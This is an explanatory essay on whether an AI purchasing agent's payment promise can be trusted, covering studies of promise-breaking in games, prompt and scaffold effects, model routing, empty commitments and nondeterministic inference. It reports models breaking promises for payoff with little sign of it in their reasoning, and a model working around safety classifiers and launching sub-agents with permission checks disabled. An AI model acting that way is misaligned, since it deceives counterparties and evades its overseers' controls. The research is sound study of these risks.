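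On average, that answer broke the promise in 56.6% of scenarios. The rate ranged from 29.4% for Qwen3-30B to 68.2% for Gemini 3 Flash. All nine models received the same prompts, so the gap reflects differences between the models, and a seller has good reason to care which one the buyer uses.

However, the experimenters supplied both the goal and the promises. The rules given to every model included the sentence "Your goal is to maximize your final payout", and the system prompt repeated the point. The 68.2% figure should therefore not be treated as the rate at which Gemini 3 Flash breaks promises in general.

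In the Public Goods game with three players, a token in the pool returns only half a token to the player who contributed it, and with more players it returns less. An agent that maximises its payout therefore contributes nothing, and breaks every promise except a promise to contribute nothing. The number of scenarios implies that each of the six possible promises, from zero to five tokens, came up equally often. Such an agent would break five promises out of six, or 83%, and both GPT-5 and GPT-5-mini broke promises at that rate at every group size. These models followed their instructions. Qwen3-30B had the same instructions but never broke a promise in this game.

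The rates therefore depend on both the model and this prompt. The same nine models might behave very differently if an operator instead wrote "keep every promise you have made, even at a cost". The experiment did not test such a prompt, so it shows how models differ under pressure to maximise but not how much a better prompt would reduce that pressure.

The prompt also asked for an action and brief reasoning, which may have affected the models' explanations. In most cases where a model broke a promise, its reasoning showed little or no awareness of doing so. A seller who monitored the agent's reasoning for talk of deception would have missed many of these broken promises.

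In *When Agents Lie*, Shi and colleagues let the agents make their own promises. Groups of five played each game for ten rounds, and the system prompt still told them to maximise their outcome. The table gives the lowest and highest rates of broken promises when all five agents used the same model.

| Model | Lowest rate | Highest rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 15.3% (Weakest Link) | 96.7% (Diner's Dilemma) |
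| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0% (Weakest Link) | 61.9% (Volunteer's Dilemma) |
| Llama-4-Maverick | 10.2% (Tragedy of the Commons) | 98.6% (El Farol Bar) |

The paper also gives a range of 0% to 98.6% for "the same model", but the lower figure is for Claude and the higher one is for Llama. Still, every model's rate varied by more than 60 points. Since the instruction to maximise stayed the same, the variation came from the rules of the game, which are also part of the model's prompt. Changing the rules changes the incentives as well as the wording, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of prompting.

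Breaking a promise doesn't always hurt somebody. In the Diner's Dilemma, players split a restaurant bill equally, so each is tempted to order the expensive dish. Llama agents broke 98.4% of their promises in this game, mostly by announcing the expensive dish and then ordering the cheap one, which left the whole group better off. GPT-5.2 agents broke promises almost as often but ordered the expensive dish. A seller would need to know how often an agent breaks its promises, which ones it breaks, and whether breaking them helps or hurts others.

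In mixed groups, an agent that took announcements at face value could earn much less than the others. One Llama agent dining with four Claude agents earned an average of 0.02 per round, while the Claude agents earned 2.62, and the gap lasted all ten rounds. Llama tended to order the cheap dish when the others announced that they would, but the others then ordered the expensive one.

### Changing only the prompt

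To separate the effect of the prompt from that of the weights, an experimenter has to keep the model fixed and change the prompt. Zhang, Chu and Krishnan (2026) did this with agents on public forums in *Toward Agentic Governance*. They gave each agent a post and a comment challenging it, and recorded how often the agent declined to respond. The table shows this rate under different system prompt policies. The conditional policy told the agent to decline in some cases and engage in others.

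| Model | No policy | Conditional policy | Always decline | Always respond |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 51.5% | 66.5% | 93.5% | 0% |
| Codex | 12.3% | 40.6% | 100% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-20B | 1.2% | 40.9% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 17.3% | 31.7% | 100% | 0% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 0% | 33.4% | 99.9% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0% | 0% | 94.2% | 0% |

Without a policy, the models differ by up to 51.5 points. Changing the policy moves each of them by more than 90 points. On this task, an operator could therefore change the agent's behaviour more by rewriting the prompt than by switching models. The task is simple and the extreme policies are blunt, so the effect on a payment decision might be smaller.

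Llama followed the order to decline everything about 94% of the time, but it never declined under the conditional policy. Zhang and colleagues had fitted that policy to Claude's behaviour, which may explain part of the failure. Still, a promise to pay if 1,000 units arrive is a conditional rule, and the seller faces the risk that a model that follows simple orders may not follow one reliably.

Text that contains no instruction can matter nearly as much. Zhang and colleagues kept the post the same and changed only the name of the forum community in the prompt. Depending on the name, Claude declined between 42.7% and 97.7% of the time, and gpt-oss-20B between 9.7% and 75%. A purchasing agent might be just as sensitive to whether its prompt calls the other side a "partner" or a "vendor", but this would need testing.

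Zhang and colleagues also compared model versions. With no policy in place, GPT-5.5's decline rate was 27.9 percentage points higher than GPT-5.4's. Claude agents using the default version declined 32% of challenges in one community, against 7% for agents explicitly set to a later version. They attribute most of this second gap to the scaffold and the active system prompt rather than the change of version. The 32% figure has a margin of error of about 15 points.

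Experiments with cooperation games suggest the same thing, though less precisely. *How Personas Can Influence Agents to Play Split or Steal* (2026) describes a study in which Proverbio and colleagues tested four models in five languages. English prompts led to more cooperation than Arabic or Mandarin ones, even though the game and the weights were the same.

*Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (2026) proposes tests that change only the format or wording of a prompt. They present the same persona in prose, a list or a table, and describe the same Prisoner's Dilemma in different words. If the agent's cooperation changes, a researcher cannot attribute that cooperation to the persona or the game alone.

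Such small changes could grow when agents respond to one another. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (2026) measures this growth as

*A* = *S*(LLM) − *S*(fixed).

*S*(fixed) is the average change in an outcome, such as the cooperation rate, when an agent with a reworded prompt plays against four simple fixed strategies. *S*(LLM) is the change when two matching language-model agents play each other.

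A made-up agent shows how large *A* could be. Suppose the agent always copies its opponent's previous move, and putting its persona in a table changes only its opening move, from cooperation to defection. In a ten-round game, its cooperation rate falls by 10 points against an opponent that always cooperates, one that always defects or one that plays at random. It falls by 50 points against an opponent that opens with cooperation and then copies, because the two take turns defecting. The average fall across these four opponents is 20 points. If two of these agents play each other, both with the table, they defect in every round. Cooperation falls by 100 points, from 100% to zero, so *A* is 100 − 20 = 80 points.

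Some changes of wording have no effect. In *Modeling Human Behavior in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Large Language Models* (2026), people cooperated 56.1% of the time with a fixed partner but only 28.5% of the time when their partners kept changing. Telling models whether their partners were fixed or changing did not reproduce this drop, and several kept cooperating at high rates, evidently because of a strong default in their weights. The comparison used only one human dataset and one set of payoffs, but it is a good reason not to assume that any given edit will change a model's behaviour, and a seller can't tell from the text alone which edits will.

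### Long prompts that change often

If a seller did obtain the buyer's prompt, it would take some time to read. In the collection that Patsakis and colleagues studied, prompts averaged 4,590 words for autonomous agents and 5,630 for chat assistants, though lengths varied widely in both groups. A simple classifier assigned about 58% of the words to tools and procedures and about 5% to safety policy. These shares are rough, because the classifier was right only about 73% of the time in a small check.

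A published prompt may also be incomplete. Patsakis and colleagues compared five prompts that Anthropic had published with leaked prompts for the same models. The published prompts averaged 3,080 words and the leaked ones 20,215, with most of the extra text about tools. Nobody has verified the leaked prompts, which may contain errors or additions, but four of the five leaked prompts contained at least 76% of the published wording. A seller who received only the published prompt might be missing most of the text the model receives.

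Prompts also change from one release to the next. In Anthropic's published prompts for its Sonnet models, Patsakis and colleagues counted an average of 1,319 words added or removed per release, over 12 releases. For Opus, the average was 1,424. They count a replaced word twice, as a removal and an addition. Leaked prompts appeared to change more than ten times as much, but they think this reflects the poor quality of the leaks.

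Patsakis and colleagues also looked for instructions that could conflict. Of the 407 prompts, 286 contained instructions to be both brief and thorough, and 85 contained language both for and against asking clarifying questions. Some of these pairs probably apply to different situations and don't conflict. Where they do, the text alone doesn't determine what the agent will do, which also depends on how strongly each instruction influences the model. The researchers did not test whether differences between prompts changed any model's behaviour.

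### One line added on Wednesday

Suppose that on Wednesday, with the seller's goods already on the road, somebody in the buyer's purchasing department adds "Always renegotiate before paying" to the prompt that all its agents share. The department wants better prices from every supplier and may not know about this promise.

On Friday the warehouse reports 1,000 units, and a rival offers the same goods for $42,000. The context contains both the agent's promise in Monday's email and the new line in the system prompt. A model that ranks the operator's instructions above the correspondence will tend to follow the new line. It writes to the seller and proposes $43,000 instead of calling the payment system. If the seller replies on Saturday, the agent has already broken its promise, even if it later pays in full.

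The seller is also in a weak position to refuse. It can't recover the goods, so accepting $43,000 may look better than a long dispute over $50,000.

Even if a model followed the new line only one time in five, the chance of payment would fall from 95% to 76%, below the 80% the seller needs.

Checking the weights would not reveal the edit, because they have not changed since Monday. A hash of the prompt would reveal it without disclosing the text, and some cryptographic proofs can cover the prompt as well as the weights. The seller would still have to find out whether the edit mattered, since an operator may also edit a prompt to fix a spelling mistake or add a tool.

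The buyer could protect the promise by writing it into the system prompt: "Pay this seller $50,000 on delivery, even if another instruction says to renegotiate." The promise would then have the same rank as the new line, and its wording would make clear that it takes priority. This is probably much safer than leaving the promise in an email, but it still relies on the model to follow the instruction and on the operator not to delete it. The buyer would not need to rely on the model if a short program controlled the payment, as suggested earlier.

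## Scaffolding code, tools and when the agent runs

An AI buyer could keep the same weights and system prompt all week and still fail to pay on Friday because of its scaffold. The scaffold selects the text the model receives, the tools it can call and sometimes which model answers. It also determines how often the agent retries a failed step, who can veto an action, and whether the agent runs again after Monday's conversation ends.

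*The Necessity of a Unified Framework for LLM Agentic Capabilities Evaluation* (Zhu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) lists differences between test harnesses, some of them routine engineering details, that can change an agent's results even when the model stays the same. One harness has a prompt of about 200 words that specifies only the output format, while another's is about 2,000 words and adds worked examples and a planning procedure. When the history gets too long, some harnesses drop the oldest messages and others summarise them. The company hosting the model can also affect results, because a request that succeeds through OpenAI's own interface may fail a content check on Microsoft's Azure service.

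Harnesses also differ in how they parse the model's output. Some models have no built-in way to call a tool, so they write the call as text in a fixed format. If that text contains a stray comma, a strict harness rejects the call, while a lenient one repairs and runs it. Under a strict harness, a purchasing agent's $50,000 payment to the seller could therefore fail because the model wrote one extra comma in the instruction.

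Zhu and colleagues want researchers who compare models to keep the harness and test environment fixed, so that any difference in scores comes from the models. They exempt commercial products, whose makers should be free to improve their harnesses. The seller is dealing with one of these products. It could learn something about the buyer's model by testing it in a standard harness, but it would learn more by testing the agent that will handle its invoice.

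### One model in two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize Foundation, shows how large these effects can be. The player has to work out each game's rules and goal without instructions. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes the company's investigation of a poor result for its model GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness deleted the model's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game afresh each time. The harness also discarded the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and used compaction, which summarises a long history, instead of discarding messages, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

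OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize later found a similar effect in its own tests of a newer OpenAI model, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. The tests used two harnesses. In the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and uses compaction.

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
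|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The best score was 62.7% in the Standard harness and 99.9% in the other, at different effort settings. When the effort setting is the same, the two harnesses' scores differ by 36 to 81 points. The setting also matters more in the Standard harness, where scores vary by 45 points across settings, compared with about 3 points in the other. Someone who knew the model and its settings could not predict its score without also knowing the harness.

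Comparisons that ignore the harness can mislead. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, many people compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, although the lower score came from a different harness, called Standard. When both models use the Standard harness, Astra leads by 55 points instead of 92.

These figures measure skill at puzzles and don't directly measure whether an agent keeps its promises. A scaffold that discards old messages could lose a promise made on Monday just as it loses an early move in a game. But an agent that remembers its own plans better might also be better at finding a way out of the promise.

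### Which model answers

An operator can pin a model's name and still get answers from a different model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 as two configurations of one model with identical weights. Fable, the version for general use, has extra safeguards that block some work in areas such as biology and cybersecurity. Mythos has looser safeguards in those areas and is available only to vetted users. The previous pair worked similarly. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 sent certain cyber, biology and chemistry requests to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

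Anthropic tested how this affects conduct by running its automated behaviour audit with the safeguards switched on. Falling back to another model made Fable 5.1's scores slightly worse on several measures because the replacement was less well aligned, though it was also less capable of helping with serious harm. Mythos 5.1, tested without the cyber safeguards, scored slightly worse on helping with forbidden cyberattacks, which Anthropic attributes to the missing safeguards. These results come from the developer's own tests, which covered misuse and other bad behaviour but not commercial promises. They do show that safety-related conduct can change while the main model's weights stay the same.

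The fallback depends on the product and the operator's code. For the newer Fable 5.2, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* explains that most Claude applications send flagged cybersecurity queries to Opus 4.8 and flagged biology queries to Opus 5. Customers who call the model from their own software have to set up a fallback themselves. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* describes similar switching for some requests to its Opus models. Test software from UK AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lets a user name up to three replacement models. It tries them in order when a safety classifier declines a request, and the user gets a refusal if they all decline.

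Suppose the 1,000 units are bottles of laboratory reagent, and the delivery note triggers a biology safeguard. One buyer's scaffold passes the request to an older model, which decides whether to pay. Another buyer has no fallback set up and gets a refusal. According to an Anthropic developer guide, a blocked request to Fable 5 still returns the code for a successful web request, with "refusal" as the reason for stopping. A carelessly written scaffold might detect the success code and no tool call, then close the task without paying.

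The provider can also change the routing. After publishing the first version of Fable 5's system card, Anthropic changed a safeguard for requests about developing advanced language models so that it sends them to an Opus model. A seller who wants to know which weights will be used on Friday therefore needs the routing rules as well as the model's name.

### Retries, sub-agents and vetoes

A scaffold can query the model several times before acting, and how it combines the answers can matter more than any single answer. Adding an instruction to renegotiate cut the buyer's chance of paying to 76%. If the buyer's scaffold asks up to three times and pays as soon as one answer says to pay, the chance rises to 1 − 0.24³, or about 99%. If it runs three sub-agents (separate copies of the agent) on the same question and pays only when all three agree, the chance falls to 0.76³, or about 44%. The weights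 and prompt are the same in both cases, but the seller should ship only in the first case. These figures assume that the answers are independent, and both move back towards 76% if the model tends to repeat itself.

A limit on rounds of tool calls can also stop an agent from making a payment. The scaffold in *Empty Commitments* allowed at most five rounds per turn. A purchasing agent with that limit might use all five to check the delivery record, the order, the invoice, the supplier's bank details and the account balance, and have none left to make the payment.

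Shashank (2026), in *FCP*, asked three Claude models for payment code with deliberately contradictory requirements: it had to keep trying until the payment succeeded, but make no more than three attempts. All three wrote code that stops after three attempts. If the bank's system is down for an hour on Friday and the attempts are a minute apart, code like this stops trying with most of the day left to retry.

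A scaffold may also send an action to a filter or a person for approval. If a finance manager has to approve a $50,000 payment, the seller depends on a human decision that no one could predict by inspecting the model. Approval can also help the seller, for instance if the manager must approve any attempt to renegotiate an agreed price.

An approval step for payments protects nobody if the model can reach the payment system by another route. Anthropic monitored Mythos 5.1 inside the company and found rare cases in which the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks. In very rare cases it launched sub-agents with the permission checks turned off. The model was trying to finish the user's task, and these incidents made up fewer than 0.01% of the monitored outputs. But a busy agent produces many outputs, so even a low rate can matter.

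### Promises the runtime cannot keep

All of this assumes that the agent is running on Friday. A chatbot's "I will remind you tomorrow" is an empty commitment if nothing will start the chatbot the next day. To test for such promises, Tang and colleagues list what an agent can do in its deployment: which tools it has, and whether it can act after the current turn, schedule a later action, keep memory between conversations, and give work to other people. A promise is feasible if the agent can use these means to carry it out when the trigger occurs and within the promised time, and empty otherwise.

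An agent may be unable to keep a promise for three reasons. It may lack the tool, as when it offers to send an email but has no email system. It may not be running when it needs to act. Or it may promise that a colleague will call when it has no way to ask one.

An agent can still fail to keep a feasible promise if it doesn't arrange to carry it out. Tang and colleagues count a promise as anchored if the agent calls a suitable tool in the same turn, for example to create the promised reminder. If the agent says "Reminder set" without having set one, they count that as a false claim. The study's failure rate is the share of responses that contain an empty promise, an unanchored promise or a false claim.

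The researchers wrote or collected 293 requests that invite such promises. Users asked for reminders, news of an event, a callback or a later delivery, or to have a preference remembered for next time. Four models with public weights and 8 to 14 billion parameters answered every request in five setups. For the main results, the system prompt contained only the time and a statement that the model was a helpful assistant.

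| Tools available | Responses that failed |
|---|---|
| None | 45.9% |
| Clock, calculator and document search | 32.8% |
| The same, plus a scheduler and reminders | 14.8% |
| The same, plus memory across conversations | 28.8% |
| The same, plus tickets and escalation to staff | 23.7% |

The last three setups each add one facility to the basic tools. The failure rate varies by 31 points, although the weights are the same in every row. Part of the change occurs because the models call a scheduler when they have one. The rest occurs because a scheduler makes "I will remind you tomorrow" a promise the model can keep, even if it writes exactly the same sentence without one.

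Adding a facility such as a scheduler or memory removes only the failures caused by its absence. When agents had a scheduler, the share of their promises about later action that failed because they would not be running fell from 54.8% to 0.2%, but they still promised to send emails they could not send. Agents given memory instead of a scheduler could remember a preference, but still promised to act at times when they would not be running.

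The same tendency in a model can also hurt in one setup and help in another. Without tools, Llama 3.1 8B failed in 50.2% of its responses, more than Gemma 4 12B or Qwen3.5 9B. With a scheduler, it backed up 77.1% of its responses with a call, while each of the other three models did so in fewer than half. Gemma and Qwen were more careful without tools, but with a scheduler Gemma refused 9.3% of the requests it could have carried out, and Qwen refused 15.0%.

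#### Telling the model about its runtime

If models make empty promises because they don't know how they are deployed, telling them should help. Tang and colleagues added a short paragraph of facts to the prompt, such as that the model runs only when the user sends a message. This cut the failure rate without tools from 45.9% to 25.0%. The paragraph made no difference when models had a scheduler, so knowing when they will run does not make them use it. Excluding replies that were actually requests for details, 7.6% of the promises that needed a scheduler call lacked one. With the paragraph, 14.0% did, although that rise may be due to chance.

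Stricter instructions, which forbade the model from promising a later action without scheduling it, removed most failures when the model had no tools. When it had a scheduler, they lowered the failure rate by only 4.4 points and raised the rate of unnecessary refusals by 8.8. Another method checked each finished reply and had the model rewrite the bad ones. With a scheduler, this lowered the failure rate by 12.5 points and raised refusals by less than one point. The rewriting never added a missing tool call, so the agent became more honest about what it would do but did not do any more.

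Without tools, OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol failed in only 4.4% of its responses. The rate was low mostly because the model told users what it could not do. With a scheduler, it left about 1% of its promises unanchored. The comparison with the other four models is loose because GPT-6.1 Sol judged all the responses in the study, including its own, and ran at a different sampling temperature.

The automatic checker behind these figures tends to overcount failures. Two people labelled 300 of the responses from the four smaller models, and their labels confirmed 69% of the failures the checker had marked. The checker often misclassified an honest refusal or a question as an empty promise. Even if every such disagreement is counted in the models' favour, the failure rate without tools is at least 31.5%.

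The failure rate also depends on the requests. The researchers wrote just over half of them from templates, and those produced more failures than the requests collected from voice assistants and customer support. In a sample of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024, empty promises were rare because few users asked for anything to happen later. The high rates therefore apply to agents that people ask to do things later, such as a purchasing agent.

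#### What this means for the seller

Before shipping, the seller can ask whether the agent has access to the bank and what will start it on Friday, such as a message from the warehouse system or a scheduled task.

A purchasing agent should be especially careful with a sentence like "our finance team will release the money". When Tang and colleagues gave the models the role of a utility company's support assistant but no tools, promises on behalf of colleagues made up 27.3% of their promises about later action, compared with 1.3% for a general assistant. A purchasing agent also speaks for a company, and may promise that other people will act when it has no way to tell them.

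Proof that the agent has scheduled a task would help, but the details need checking. The study counted a promise as anchored if the agent called the right kind of tool, even if it set the wrong date. It also covered only the turn in which the agent made the promise, so it did not test whether anything happened later. If the scheduled task only restarts the agent on Friday with an instruction to deal with the invoice, the model decides again, with the rival's quote in its context.

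### Letting code make the payment

The buyer can avoid that second decision by using a payment program of the kind suggested earlier. If the warehouse system records 1,000 units by the deadline, the program sends the $50,000 without querying the model. The buyer could even switch to another model on Thursday without affecting the promise.

Shashank offers a way to test whether code really has this effect. He treats the model's output as an input that can take any value, and asks whether a rule still holds. If it holds whatever the model writes, the scaffold enforces the rule. If it holds only as long as the model itself behaves, the scaffold delegates the rule to the model. If it can fail even when the model behaves, the rule is broken. For the payment, enforcement means that

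C(*x*, *o*) = pay

for every text *x* the model could write and every outside input *o* in which 1,000 units have arrived on time. A proof of this covers every possible set of weights, including a model that somebody has tricked with a planted message.

He applied the method to an agent that handles returns for an online shop. A guard of 91 lines of Python enforced eight of the nine rules the method could check and broke the ninth, which contradicted another of the shop's rules. A plain scaffold, which runs whatever the model proposes, delegated every rule to the model, and the first counterexample the software found was a $406 refund on the first turn.

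Three Claude models then played the assistant in 18 runs. They ignored a planted note saying that a refund was already approved, and the guard never had to block a proposal. Shashank had also made eight faulty versions of the guard, and six of the faults could not show up as long as the model followed the rules. A long record of good behaviour may therefore be no evidence that the code would work if the model behaved badly. The study covers one small agent and has a single author, but the distinction between enforced and delegated rules applies to any scaffold.

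Blocking a bad action is easier than ensuring a good one. A guard can stop a refund by refusing to pass it on, but keeping the promise to the seller requires a payment to go through. Code can also start a required action, as the guard in the returns agent did when the rules demanded a handover to a human. But the payment program also needs a working bank connection and enough money in the account, and the agent might have spent that money by Friday unless the buyer had put it in escrow.

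The weights can still affect the outcome through the program's inputs. If a model reads the delivery note and enters the number of units, a misreading can stop the payment. The buyer may reasonably want to pay only for goods in acceptable condition, and may ask a model to judge that from photographs. The model's judgement would then decide whether the payment is made, and could give an unwilling buyer an excuse not to pay. The model must also be unable to edit or switch off the program, and if the seller is to rely on the program, the operator must be unable to do so either.

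Someone still has to translate the promise into code correctly. Each of Shashank's ten programming tasks contained a contradiction, so no program could satisfy the whole request. Yet the code that three models wrote passed all or nearly all of the tests the same models had written for it. In one task, a shop's checkout, all three models detected the contradiction and each resolved it differently. In the other nine, they all made the same choice, so agreement between models did not show that the request was clear.

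The promise to the seller also has gaps. A truck might reach the warehouse gate at 11 p.m. on Friday with 1,000 units, 12 of them broken, and the staff might not count the units until Saturday morning. The buyer and seller could both read the payment program and agree that it was correct, yet still expect different results from that delivery. Working through a few such cases before the goods leave would take them very little effort.

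## Sampling randomness and numerical variation

If a payment program runs without the model, chance has little effect on what happens on Friday. If the model decides whether to pay, the outcome also depends on how the sampler draws tokens and on rounding errors in computing their probabilities. The agent can then pay in one run and refuse in the next, even with the same weights, prompt and scaffold.

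### Temperature and seeds

At each step the network gives every possible next token a score. The sampler turns the scores into probabilities with a formula called softmax:

P(*i*) = exp(*s*ᵢ / *T*) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ / *T*)

Here *s*ᵢ is the score of token *i*, the sum runs over all tokens, and *T* is the temperature, which the operator usually sets. Suppose for simplicity that Friday's decision depends on one token with two options, "keep" with a score of 2 and "break" with a score of 0. The chance of breaking the promise is then 1 / (1 + *e*^(2/*T*)).

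| Temperature | Chance of "keep" | Chance of "break" |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 73% | 27% |
| 1 | 88% | 12% |
| 0.5 | 98% | 2% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0% |

A low temperature magnifies the differences between scores. The formula doesn't work at exactly 0, so at that setting the software picks the token with the highest score, which is called greedy decoding. A buyer who raised the temperature from 0.5 to 1 would make a broken promise between six and seven times as likely.

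The top_p cut-off can matter as much. If "break" has a probability of 0.5%, it can still be sampled with a top_p of 0.999 but not with a top_p of 0.99. A change of default like Anthropic's could therefore make a rare breach impossible, at least at that token.

Computers draw tokens with a pseudo-random number generator, which produces a sequence of numbers from one starting number, the seed. At temperature 1, the sampler might choose "keep" if the next number between 0 and 1 is below 0.88, and "break" otherwise. A seed that produces 0.93 then gives "break" in every run with the same scores and temperature. At temperature 0.5 the cut-off is 0.98, so the same seed gives "keep". Fixing the seed selects one of the possible outcomes and makes it repeatable as long as the probabilities stay the same, but it doesn't make the agent more trustworthy.

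### How one early token can change the outcome

A real agent writes many tokens of reasoning before it pays or refuses, and each token becomes part of the context for the next. A trivial difference near the start can therefore change its later reasoning and actions. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) ran three models in two scaffolds on 500 software repair tasks, ten times at each of two temperatures, for a total of 60,000 runs.

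In one task, two runs of the model Qwen3-32B began with the same 93 tokens. One then continued with "Let me search for the Paginator class" and the other with "Let me check the Django source code". In the first run, the model searched one file and put its change in the wrong place. In the second, it searched a whole directory, found the right place and solved the task. Runs of a purchasing agent might diverge in a similar way. If the agent's reasoning starts with the delivery record, it may see 1,000 units and pay, but if it starts with current market offers, it reads the rival's quote first.

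Many differences between runs are harmless. In 1,140 runs of tool-using agents, *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) found that agents usually called the same tools in the same order and varied only the arguments, the details filled in for each call. This variation had no significant effect on success, but it could matter in a payment call, where the arguments include the amount and the account number.

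*Same Patient, Different Order* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports more serious variation in agents given clinical tasks in a simulated records system. The researchers ran each task five times with identical inputs. At temperature 0.7, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model placed orders in 43 tasks. In 26 of these it placed an order in only some runs, and in 28 it changed a coded value, a dose or the substance to be measured between runs. The researchers tested only two small, compressed models and do not claim that these rates apply to others.

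### Why temperature 0 is not repeatable

The two Qwen runs that split at token 94 both used greedy decoding (temperature 0), which involves no random draw. They differed because of rounding. Computers store numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each addition, so the order of the additions can change the total. With three significant digits, (1000 + 4) + 4 gives 1000, because each 4 is rounded away, while 1000 + (4 + 4) gives 1008, which rounds to 1010. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (Thinking Machines Lab, 2025) includes a short program that adds the same eight numbers in 10,000 random orders and gets 102 different totals, though the true sum is zero.

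An ordinary server processes requests from many users together in a batch, and the size of the batch can change the order in which numbers are added. Small programs called kernels do the arithmetic, and they divide it up differently for different batch sizes to keep the whole chip busy. In a large batch, each of the chip's cores can add up one request's numbers from start to finish. In a small batch, several cores may share one sum and combine their partial totals at the end. Batch size depends on traffic, so an agent's scores can vary slightly with the number of other people using the server.

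Repeating the same multiplication 1,000 times on one chip gives identical results. Thinking Machines Lab, an AI company, therefore rejects the common explanation that numerical variation in ordinary text generation comes from cores finishing in an unpredictable order. The server would return the same outputs if it received exactly the same set of requests again, but no single user controls that set.

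Tiny changes in the scores matter only when two tokens are nearly tied. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which a model assigned a probability of 49.75% to "know" and 43.91% to "have" on one system. On another, "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%.

*Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (Cooper, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) found near-ties, where the scores of the top two tokens are within 0.1 of each other, at about 1% of positions. Moving to another type of GPU, the chip that runs the model, typically changed the gap between the top two scores by about 0.06. The gap between "keep" and "break" in the example is 2, about 30 times the size of that change, so rounding would hardly ever flip that token directly. But 1,000 tokens of reasoning contain around ten near-ties, and flipping one of them could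 lead to a context in which "keep" no longer has the higher score.

#### One prompt, 80 answers

In September 2025, Thinking Machines Lab ran the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature 0 on Qwen3-235B, a large model with public weights. The lab got 80 different responses, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens, which ended with "Feynman was born on May 11, 1918, in". At token 103, 992 responses continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

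The lab then switched to batch-invariant kernels. *CoRun* (2026) defines a kernel as batch-invariant if a request's output does not depend on the rest of the batch or on the request's position in it. The lab did this by fixing the order of every sum. For example, its method always cuts a list of 1,000 numbers into pieces of 256, 256, 256 and 232, whereas an ordinary kernel may change the number of pieces to suit the load. With the new kernels, all 1,000 answers were identical.

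Making the results repeatable slowed the server. In a separate test with a smaller model, 1,000 requests took 26 seconds with the standard software and 55 seconds with the first deterministic version. An improved kernel reduced the deterministic version's time to 42 seconds.

In *Detent*, Xin, Feng and colleagues (2026) ran 1,319 school maths problems at temperature 0 under three levels of server load, to see how often load changes a model's conclusion as well as its wording. With standard settings, the text of Qwen3-30B's answers changed on 790 problems, but the final answer changed on only 33. For Llama-3.1-70B, the figures were 484 and 16. Each model's overall accuracy stayed nearly the same at every load, so accuracy scores would not have revealed the changed answers. Conclusions might change more often when an agent makes a payment decision after several tool calls, because it has more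 chances to diverge than in a maths problem.

### Deterministic serving since 2025

Two widely used open-source programs for running models, vLLM and SGLang, now have deterministic modes. According to vLLM's earlier documentation, its mode worked only on NVIDIA's newer data-centre chips. According to vLLM's *Batch Invariance*, the mode now also works on older NVIDIA chips and some AMD and Intel hardware, and a separate version of vLLM supports some of Huawei's Ascend chips. Whoever runs the software has to switch the mode on, so an operator that rents a model through a provider's interface depends on the provider to do so.

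Few operators seem to have used deterministic inference for live services at first. *LLM-42* (January 2026) describes it as largely confined to debugging and verification. In one of the paper's tests, a single request that required determinism cut the throughput of its whole batch by 56%.

Newer methods slow generation much less. Xin and colleagues found that the built-in modes of vLLM and SGLang took 1.67 to 10.3 times as long per token as standard settings, while their own system, Detent, took 1.04 to 1.17 times as long. Detent keeps the fast kernels and fixes the few values that let the batch affect which kernel runs. *BlockLock* (2026) instead fixes the shape of the batch and reports a slowdown of 5% to 7%. Both systems' figures come from their own developers, but they suggest that speed is becoming a weaker reason for a buyer to refuse a seller's request for repeatable runs.

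Detent also makes random sampling repeatable. At temperature 1 with fixed seeds, three models each reproduced all 512 answers exactly, even when the other requests in the batch changed. SGLang's deterministic mode failed a similar test whenever another request in the batch used greedy decoding or top_p. An agent can therefore be repeatable at temperature 1 on one server but not at temperature 0 on another.

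#### Differences between chips and software versions

Batch invariance does not guarantee identical results on different machines. Thinking Machines Lab notes that changing the GPU or the version of PyTorch, the underlying software library, may still change the result. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026), which argues against deterministic inference, adds driver versions to the list.

Cooper, Jeong and colleagues ran models at temperature 0 on three types of NVIDIA chip. Depending on the model and the test, the text differed between at least two of the chips for 31% to 100% of problems. They then wrote kernels that add numbers in the same order on every chip. This removed the differences in 11 of 12 combinations of model and test, and left a single differing token in the twelfth. They did not test chips from other manufacturers.

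They also traced an apparent hardware effect to the prompt. The standard template for Llama 3.2 inserts the current date, so runs before and after midnight receive different text. This produced apparent differences between chips of up to 37.6%. For the same reason, a seller who tests the buyer's agent on Monday could see it behave differently on Friday.

### A promise as a probability

When an operator can commit only to a probability of payment, the number of promises matters. If each one fails with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one failure in *n* cases is

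1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

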